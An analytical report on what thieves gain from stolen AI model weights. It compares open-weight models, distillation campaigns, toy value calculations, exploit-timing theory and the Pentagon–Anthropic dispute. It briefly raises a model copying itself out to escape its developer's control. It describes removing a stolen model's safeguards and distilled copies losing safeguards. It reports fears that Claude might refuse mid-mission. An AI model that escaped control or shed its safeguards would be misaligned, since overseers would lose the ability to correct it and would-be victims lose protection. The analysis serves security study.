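Finally, the developer can hurry to release a stronger model, so that defenders have something better than the thief does. Rushing leaves less time for safety testing, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could make the race between developers worse. A newer model can find flaws that the stolen one would miss, and it can restore a country's lead in the technology. But Nevo worries more about someone using a stolen model "to do something terrible", and a better model released a few months later would hardly help against that.

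## Substitutes for theft: open-weight models and distilled copies

Anyone with enough chips can already legally run a capable AI model that no provider can monitor, patch or switch off. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that honest users benefit because they can keep their data private and rely on a model that a provider can't change or retire. A spy or a criminal gets the same benefits. The marginal value of theft is what stolen weights add beyond the best option the thief already has, so it depends largely on how much better the stolen model is than the best free one.

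### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting back to its release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure combines many tests of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for hacking alone, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to 16 October.

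The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern in an earlier Z.ai model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, released in June, was about as good overall as a closed model from the previous December, but as good at hacking as one from February.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
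| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model matched closed models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, which CAISI chose before seeing any results and kept partly secret, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. The longer estimates are therefore probably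 closer to the gap a user would notice on tasks new to the model.

The scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice matters:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer hard multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| PortBench (secret) | Rewrite a program in another language | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
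| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's code | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |

CAISI ran these tests with the American models' classifiers switched off, so the scores show roughly what a thief would get. A paying customer who asked for the same attacks would often be blocked. GLM-5.2 never refused on a set of ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker may therefore get more from a weaker model without a classifier than from a stronger model with one.

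A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much the models differ in ability. CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10 to the power of 460/400, or about 14. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61% chance.

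A lag of a few months can matter more when it spans a jump in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from February, just before the jump. A thief who had Mythos Preview that summer would have had a model that scored well over twice as high on ExploitBench as the best open-weight model. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so comparisons with released models understate what a thief could gain by stealing an unreleased one.

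Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was better at ordinary work than at hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of website coding. But when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it also failed to use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, while the best American models succeeded with about 20.

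Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which makes those averages less reassuring. The network had no active defenders, but some real networks don't have them either. The security firm Irregular also tested Kimi K3 on longer hacking tasks that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could do so by the summer. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular interprets this as a sign that the gap on some long tasks may be shrinking.

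### What a free model as good as a stolen one would change

GLM-5.3 offers a rough test of what a leak of Mythos Preview might have done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since its release. He had concluded that a leak of Mythos Preview would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

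By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by this but was nervous about it. A run of critical software flaws, which people were calling "Black October", had just been disclosed. The disclosures don't show who found the flaws or with which models, and many may be a sign of defenders doing their job.

It is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Lambert's account implies that GLM-5.3's weights were out by about early September. Subtracting Barry's estimate of six to seven months gives February or March, before Mythos Preview appeared.

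Even if the two models were equal, the comparison would understate the danger of a theft in April. By September, companies with early access to Mythos Preview had spent about five months looking for flaws and fixing them. Everyone also knew that GLM-5.3 was available, whereas a secret theft would have given nobody a reason to fix flaws faster.

For some attacks, a free model is already good enough. Browser makers may publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can learn what the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. As Lambert notes, an attacker would still have to get the victim to visit a prepared website. A stolen model might find the attack faster or more reliably, but the attacker would still have to lure the victim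 to the site.

### Who runs their own models

Some users in the published cases also ran models themselves, including the Chinese police user, the consultant in Mali and the defence researcher with the Taiwan scenario. Others moved to open-source models after Anthropic caught them.

OpenAI and Anthropic learned about the local models in Mali and China because the same people also used ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who used only a local model would have left no logs with a provider. Suppose 60 hacking teams use only an API, 20 use both an API and a local model, and 20 use only a local model. If providers catch a quarter of the teams that use their APIs, they find 15 API-only teams and 5 mixed ones. The published cases would be the same if 2,000 teams, instead of 20, used only local models.

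A seized computer or an informant could still reveal a self-run model, but an attack alone is poor evidence of one. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. The attackers could have used a local model, an API or both.

A second weak clue is that software for attacking networks with AI agents is now freely available. Anthropic says the method it documented in the GTG-1002 campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Its evidence comes from people using Claude, but a team that has built its attack around such software should find it easier to switch models after a ban than a team that has to start again.

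Price probably doesn't keep many people away from open-weight models. AISI compared advertised prices for a hacking test of 100 million tokens, which came to about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who runs a model privately pays for chips instead, which may cost more.

Defenders run these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Incident responders have at least two reasons to prefer a local model. A provider's classifier may block the attack code they have to examine, and their evidence can contain passwords and customers' data. Either reason could explain Hugging Face's choice, so the choice alone doesn't show that an American model had refused to help.

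Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on whether the defender has staff who can run a model.

### How distillation turns answers into a lasting model

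An AI developer that wants a model closer to a particular closed one can try to copy the closed model's abilities through distillation. The developer writes many questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or planning a long task, and sends them to the closed model. It saves the answers and can discard bad ones, for example by running code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model on the rest. Engineers call the closed model the teacher and the developer's model the student.

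During training, the student is given each question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. If it gave the teacher's actual token a 10% chance, training adjusts its weights to make that token slightly more likely. After enough examples, the student also answers new questions more like the teacher. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the student learns little from the final answer to a maths problem, such as 42, while several hundred tokens of working can teach it a method it can use on other problems.

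Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil someone else's model, against its terms of use. A provider that discovers this can ban the accounts and cut off API access, but the company keeps the saved answers and the weights of the model it trained on them.

A distilled copy is partial, however. The student model learns from the teacher's answers and can miss skills that those answers don't use. It may also be too small to learn everything the teacher can do. The developer needs chips and engineers to train the model as well as to run it, so distillation suits an AI company much better than a criminal gang. The provider also logs the questions and answers while the developer is still collecting them.

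### The September 2026 advisory and Anthropic's cases

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

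Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or up to about 850 per account. Alibaba wanted the written-out reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

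Because the collection ran through Claude, Anthropic could see which skills Alibaba wanted. It could also see Alibaba using Claude to build its training systems and to research the design of new models. A company would normally hide all of this from a competitor.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation when the White House made it in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes an embassy statement that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Neither reply addresses the details that Anthropic and the agencies published in September.

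The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the agencies must have the dates or the list wrong. This error doesn't disprove the main accusation. Anthropic supports it with evidence from its own logs, and Just Security notes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Neither company is neutral, though, because Anthropic competes with the accused companies and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

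The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's release. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have used them to build one from scratch in that time.

### How much ability carries over

Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and long tasks, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. "Significant" can't be converted into months of progress. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model.

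The best way to measure the effect of distillation would be to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the closed model's answers. Kimi K3 is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how well it would have done without Claude. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did worse at hacking than expected from its general ability. That is plausible, because Fable 5's classifiers block many hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few hacking answers to train on. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training the model to hack.

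Chinese developers' own skill is another explanation for their progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest reason for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work, having released models in the same series since 2021. This explanation is compatible with distillation, because turning millions of answers into a better model takes skill, but it casts doubt on the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what all six companies do.

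Providers can reduce what a distilled copy learns, for example by hiding their models' reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers. A distiller may then unknowingly train on worse material, a risk that a thief with the original weights doesn't face. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plan would worry Chinese labs much.

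A spy or a criminal can benefit from distillation done by someone else. The agencies say Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models. Anyone who downloads a GLM model gets whatever ability Z.ai managed to copy, while OpenAI's logs contain only the requests Z.ai sent.

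## A way to put a value on lasting, unobserved use

The marginal value of theft varies by task, because a provider's logs and restrictions barely affect some kinds of work and rule out others.

For each task, the thief has three alternatives to theft: API access, an open-weight model, or no model at all. API access is worth the value of the answers minus the exposure cost. The monthly gain from theft is:

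gain = value of the stolen model − the highest of (API value − exposure cost, open-weight value, 0)

A negative gain counts as zero, because someone who holds stolen weights can still use the API or a free model for any task where that works better.

### Two invented thieves

The numbers below are inventions, meant only to illustrate the method. They share one arbitrary unit and are net of running costs such as API fees and chips. The first thief is a state intelligence service with three tasks:

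| Task | API value | Exposure cost | Open-weight | Stolen | Best alternative | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 | API, 9 | 1 |
| Choosing targets | 40 | 60 | 25 | 40 | Open-weight, 25 | 15 |
| Finding software flaws | 5 | 60 | 30 | 60 | Open-weight, 30 | 30 |

The stolen model adds little for translation, because the API does the work equally well and most of the texts are dull. For choosing targets, the API's advice is worth 40, but a provider that learned the list could warn everyone on it. The service would rather accept worse advice from an open-weight model, so the stolen model adds 15. For finding flaws, the API is worth only 5 because the provider's classifiers block most requests, and the provider can log the blocked requests too. The stolen model adds 30 here.

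The first month's gain is 46. Later gains are smaller because free models improve and defenders fix flaws. Suppose the gain shrinks by 10% a month, and the service values a gain next month at 0.99 of the same gain now. Each month then adds 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 times as much as the month before, giving 46, 41, 36.5, and so on. The sum of this series is its first term divided by one minus the ratio, which is 46/(1 − 0.891), or about 422.

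About three-quarters of that total comes in the first year. If the service could use the model for only one month, it would get 46, so most of the value comes from keeping the copy.

The second thief is a criminal group with two tasks:

| Task | API value | Exposure cost | Open-weight | Stolen | Best alternative | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fraud messages | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1 | API or open-weight, 2.8 | 0 |
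| Breaking into networks | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | Open-weight, 3.5 | 1.5 |

The stolen model is the worst choice for fraud messages because the group would have to rent a lot of chips to run it, and a much smaller model writes them well enough. For break-ins, it adds 1.5 a month. Criminal groups have less reason to count on next year, since their members may be arrested or fall out with each other. If this group values each month at 0.8 of the one before, and the benefit shrinks by the same 10% a month, each month is worth 0.72 of the previous one and the total is 1.5/0.28, or about 5.

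Impatience explains only a small part of the difference between 422 and 5. If the group were as patient as the state, its total would still be about 14.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the service could hide its requests from the provider completely, which no method yet allows for a leading model. Its losses from exposure would disappear, and the API would be as good as the stolen copy for translation and choosing targets. The monthly gain from holding the copy would fall from 46 to 30, and the remaining 30 would all come from finding flaws. By this estimate, secrecy is worth 16 a month and freedom from the provider's restrictions is worth 30.

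However, that split depends on which obstacle the provider removes first. If the provider lifted its restrictions but kept its logs, the API would be worth 60 for finding flaws, minus 60 for exposure. The service would still prefer the open-weight model, and theft would still add 46 a month. The API can replace the stolen copy for this task only if the provider removes both obstacles.

The exposure cost is probably the hardest number to estimate, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the example, the service stops using the API to choose targets once the exposure cost exceeds 15, because the open-weight model is then the better option. Above that threshold, the stolen model adds 15 whether the true cost is 20 or 2,000.

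The state's total is sensitive to the rate of shrinkage, falling from 422 at 10% a month to about 150 at 30%. A constant percentage is also a simplification, since a free model may catch up completely. If open-weight models improved steadily and matched the stolen model on all three tasks after six months, the total would be about 160. Six months is within the range of measured gaps, so 30% is probably more realistic than 10% for a newly released model. A model its developer hasn't released to the public could stay ahead longer.

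### The odds of success and the cost of being caught

These totals assume that the thief already has the weights. Before attempting the theft, a thief has to allow for failure and for the consequences of discovery:

expected value = chance of success × total gain − cost of the attempt − chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose the state service has a 30% chance of success, spends 20 on the attempt, and faces a 50% chance of being caught, which would cost it 100. If the total gain from success is 422, the attempt is worth about 127 − 20 − 50 = 57. If the total is 150, the attempt is worth 45 − 20 − 50 = −25, so the service should not make it. A criminal group with a 5% chance of success would expect to gain about 0.27 before costs, so spending even 1 on the attempt would produce an expected loss.

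Being caught can have consequences beyond punishment. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on the motives for theft, Banerjee notes that a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned that it had stolen a leading American model. Developers would also tighten their security, so a thief might have only "one chance" and have to decide when to take it, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances.

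### When to use a secret that may not survive its use

Governments have faced a similar decision when they secretly know of a zero-day, a software flaw with no publicly available fix. An agency with a good exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, can use it now and risk alerting the defenders, or save it for a crisis and risk someone else finding the flaw first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

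They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it this year. Its stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner knows only how high they are now and how likely each level is in future years. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

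Let *u* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value of a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The exploit's value, *V*, is then:

*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the exploit, gains *G*, and may still have it afterwards. The second covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for *V* gives:

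*V* = *uG* / [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the stakes with the roll of a die. With a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.4 and a *w* of 0.9, an owner who uses the exploit every year gains 3.5 on average each time, so the exploit is worth 3.5/0.64, or about 5.5. An owner who waits for a 3 or higher acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time, which raises the exploit's value to 3/0.52, or about 5.8. Waiting for a 6 lowers the value to about 2.9, because the exploit will probably stop working first.

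With persistence fixed at 0.8, greater stealth makes the exploit more valuable and gives the owner less reason to wait:

| Stealth | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Use it on a 3 or higher | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | Use it on a 3 or higher | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | Use it on a 2 or higher | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | Use it every year | 12.5 |

Greater persistence also makes the exploit more valuable, but it encourages the owner to wait. Rare, very high stakes also encourage waiting. If the six rolls pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold in the example rises from a 3 to a 4. Axelrod and Iliev think the stakes in international affairs look more like these, whereas a criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same every year. When stakes are constant, the owner should use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

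The model fits Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was probably low. Its designers took great care over stealth, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were very high, since delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three conditions favoured using the worm quickly, which is apparently what happened.

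Their example of bad timing is from September 2010, when China stopped exporting rare-earth metals while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other importers then invested in supplies from elsewhere. China could have kept its hold over the market for years if it had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev argue that it should have waited for a bigger dispute. That is easier to see in hindsight, and they admit that second-guessing a government is always problematic.

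### How long secret flaws last

The best figures on how long exploits last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaw. About a quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last.

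Those figures support keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that if flaws last long enough and others rarely find them, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one from the NSA's stock.

But the group may have been unusually good at finding flaws that nobody else would. Exploits it had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, similarly estimated an average of about one year and a maximum of three. If exploits are equally likely to fail in any month, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 1% stop working each month, while an average of one year means about 8%.

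Keeping a supply of working exploits is expensive because they expire. RAND estimated that one programme would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. These are some of the few real prices available for the "finding software flaws" row in the state's table, although a model that finds flaws does only part of the work of building and maintaining a weapon.

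AI has probably shortened these lifetimes since 2017. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. According to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026. An agency saving one of those bugs for a crisis may have lost the use of it that month or soon afterwards, though Microsoft was struggling to fix the bugs as fast as the model found them.

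Exploits may also be getting harder to use without exposing them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from little more than a rough idea of the flaw, well before a public fix was available. If a rough idea is enough, an agency that uses an exploit even once may reveal enough for others to find and fix the flaw.

As more people look for flaws, persistence falls, and under Axelrod and Iliev's model governments should respond by using their exploits sooner and for smaller stakes. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green has raised the possibility that software companies could use AI to find and fix so many flaws that governments run short of exploits. Axelrod and Iliev thought in 2014 that new versions of software would keep renewing the supply.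 Both effects are real, and it is too early to know which will be larger. In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Jason Healey (2026) argue that the expected flood of AI-found flaws already requires changes to how the US government decides which ones to keep.

### Why stolen weights are different

An agency risks losing a zero-day each time it uses one, but it can run stolen weights repeatedly and still have the same file. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the weights' stealth equals their persistence, so *P* − *S* is zero and the agency has no reason to wait, as the last row of the stealth table shows. The formula also reproduces the worked example. With use in every period, a gain of 46, a persistence of 0.9 and a *w* of 0.99, it gives 46/(1 − 0.891), or 422. An asset with a 10% monthly chance of becoming worthless has the same expected value as one that steadily loses 10% a month.

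A stolen model is therefore useful for routine work as well as emergencies. An intelligence service might save its best exploit for a war, but it has no similar reason to hold back a model that can summarise intercepted documents every day.

Acting on the model's output is riskier than running the model. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a popular system administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that signs of AI use in the code included textbook Python formatting and a severity score the AI had made up. Google told the software's maker, which fixed the flaw. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack.

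Those signs revealed that the attackers had used an AI model, but they wouldn't have shown whether it was stolen. A thief can also remove made-up scores and tidy comments from the code before using it. Repeated attacks beyond the ability of any public model would be stronger evidence of theft. The risk of discovery is therefore higher for exploits, which have to reach somebody else's computer, than for translations, which can stay inside the service's own building.

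Discovery would reduce the copy's value to the thief, since the developer could warn targets and look for the same flaws, but the thief would still have the weights. Suppose acting on the output adds a 5% monthly chance of discovery. Even if discovery destroyed the whole gain, the state's total would fall only from 422 to about 300.

The theft itself does resemble using a zero-day, because the thief may lose its way into the developer's network by using it. Suppose a service has a way in and expects a new model in three months that would be worth 60% more to it. If its access has a 90% chance of surviving each month, it has a 73% chance of lasting until then. Waiting is therefore worth 0.73 × 1.6, or about 1.17 times as much as stealing now, so the service should wait. If the monthly chance is 80%, waiting is worth only about 0.82 times as much, and the service should steal the current model.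 A service that expects to get in repeatedly can plan to steal both.

### Reasons to think the weights are worth little

Banerjee considers seven motives for stealing weights and doubts several of them. Two of the doubts are sound. A thief who sold public access could not match the developer's prices, and a thief would learn little from the weights about building the next model unless the developer had trained the stolen model on internal documents. These doubts matter little for the thieves described here, because the service in the example sells nothing, builds no models, and gains only from using the copy privately.

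A more serious objection is that the best free open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the leading models, which would leave little reason to steal one. If they caught up with the stolen copy in two months, the state's total would fall to about 70, roughly what the earlier example subtracted for the attempt and the risk of being caught. Even a theft that was certain to succeed would then barely break even.

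However, most measured gaps are longer than two months, and a model can be further behind in a particular skill than in general ability. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* notes that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest leading models in hacking, which accounts for 30 of the state's 46. Banerjee's objection should be much more convincing to a thief interested mainly in translation.

Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights would fetch much money, though another state might pay $100 million or more for them. A sensible buyer would pay no more than the weights' marginal value to it, which could be high if its alternatives are poor. The seller can sell the same file several times, but each buyer is another party that could expose the theft. Banerjee does not expect states to publish stolen weights either, because of the diplomatic consequences. An activist who believes that models should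 be free might publish them, but would not benefit from the secrecy valued here. The remaining possibility on the list is that a model copies itself out to escape its developer's control. In that case, there is no human thief whose alternatives could go in the table.

Banerjee sees more value in removing a model's safeguards and in stealing a model before its release, and both fit the calculation. A thief who removes the safeguards can get a value of 60 from finding flaws, compared with 5 through the API. A thief can't buy access to an unreleased model at all, and free models may take longer to catch up with it.

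The post gives most weight to unreleased models that speed up AI research, such as one that makes a lagging country's researchers five times as productive. For a country with its own AI industry, that speedup would add a row to the table, perhaps the largest. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model without this ability may be less valuable to steal, but it could still be worth a lot to some thieves. For example, an intelligence service could have used Mythos Preview's hacking ability without training any models.

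## What intelligence services gain from a model nobody else can see or switch off

A government that can negotiate with an AI developer can lawfully get much of what a thief would gain by stealing the model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national security customers. Partner companies such as Palantir, which makes defence software, host Claude inside secure military networks.

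### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this arrangement. Anthropic hands over a finished model and then cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before use. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and attacking computer networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

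| | Ordinary API access | Claude Gov on a classified network | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic read the requests? | Yes, within any retention agreement | No | No |
| Can Anthropic switch the model off? | Yes | No | No |
| Do Anthropic's terms limit the uses? | Yes | Yes | Not in practice |
| Who can train out the refusals? | Anthropic | Anthropic, in a new version | The thief |
| Does the user get new versions? | Yes | Yes, after testing | Only by stealing again |

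In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit on its models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, worried that Claude might work out what a mission was for and stop helping. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. In a memo of 2 March 2026, he argued that Anthropic could also try to disable the model during an operation. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, under laws that let him exclude technology that someone might sabotage. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

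Anthropic sued in two courts. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, it told the appeals court in Washington that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to change or stop a running model. In the California case, the government offered no evidence to the contrary, backed away from the claim about secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

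The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 and under a different law. On the kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s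 Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the request.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Nobody showed that Anthropic could interfere with a model while it was running, but a customer who wants next year's version depends on the company that trains it. Someone who steals the weights is worse off here, because the company won't supply them with the next version.

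A supplier can also learn about an operation without reading any prompts. Part of Michael's case was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the raid of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The executive may have asked only after the raid became public. Military planners would still rather avoid such questions, and they can if they run a stolen copy of the model, because no supplier is involved.

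Replacing an AI supplier is slow and expensive even for the Pentagon. Defense One's sources thought it could take three months or more to get a comparable tool onto classified networks, and perhaps over a year to replace everything Claude did there. A source close to Palantir called swapping the models simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but staff also have to learn which of the new model's answers to distrust. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI, Newsday reported. OpenAI soon added limits on surveillance to its deal, so the Pentagon still faced conditions after changing suppliers.

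### Private copies and European dependence

In 2025 the US government also put the weights of a commercial OpenAI model on Venado, its supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory shared by scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists could ask the model about work they could never send to a company over the internet.

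European governments have less bargaining power. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 covered all foreign nationals, so it applied to British officials as well as Chinese ones. Europeans already had reason to worry about depending on American companies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court. A European government can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model itself or using a European developer such as Mistral.

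States clearly value control and privacy, but these cases all involve lawful supply, so none is evidence that a state has tried to steal weights or wants to.

### Work a service would keep from a foreign company

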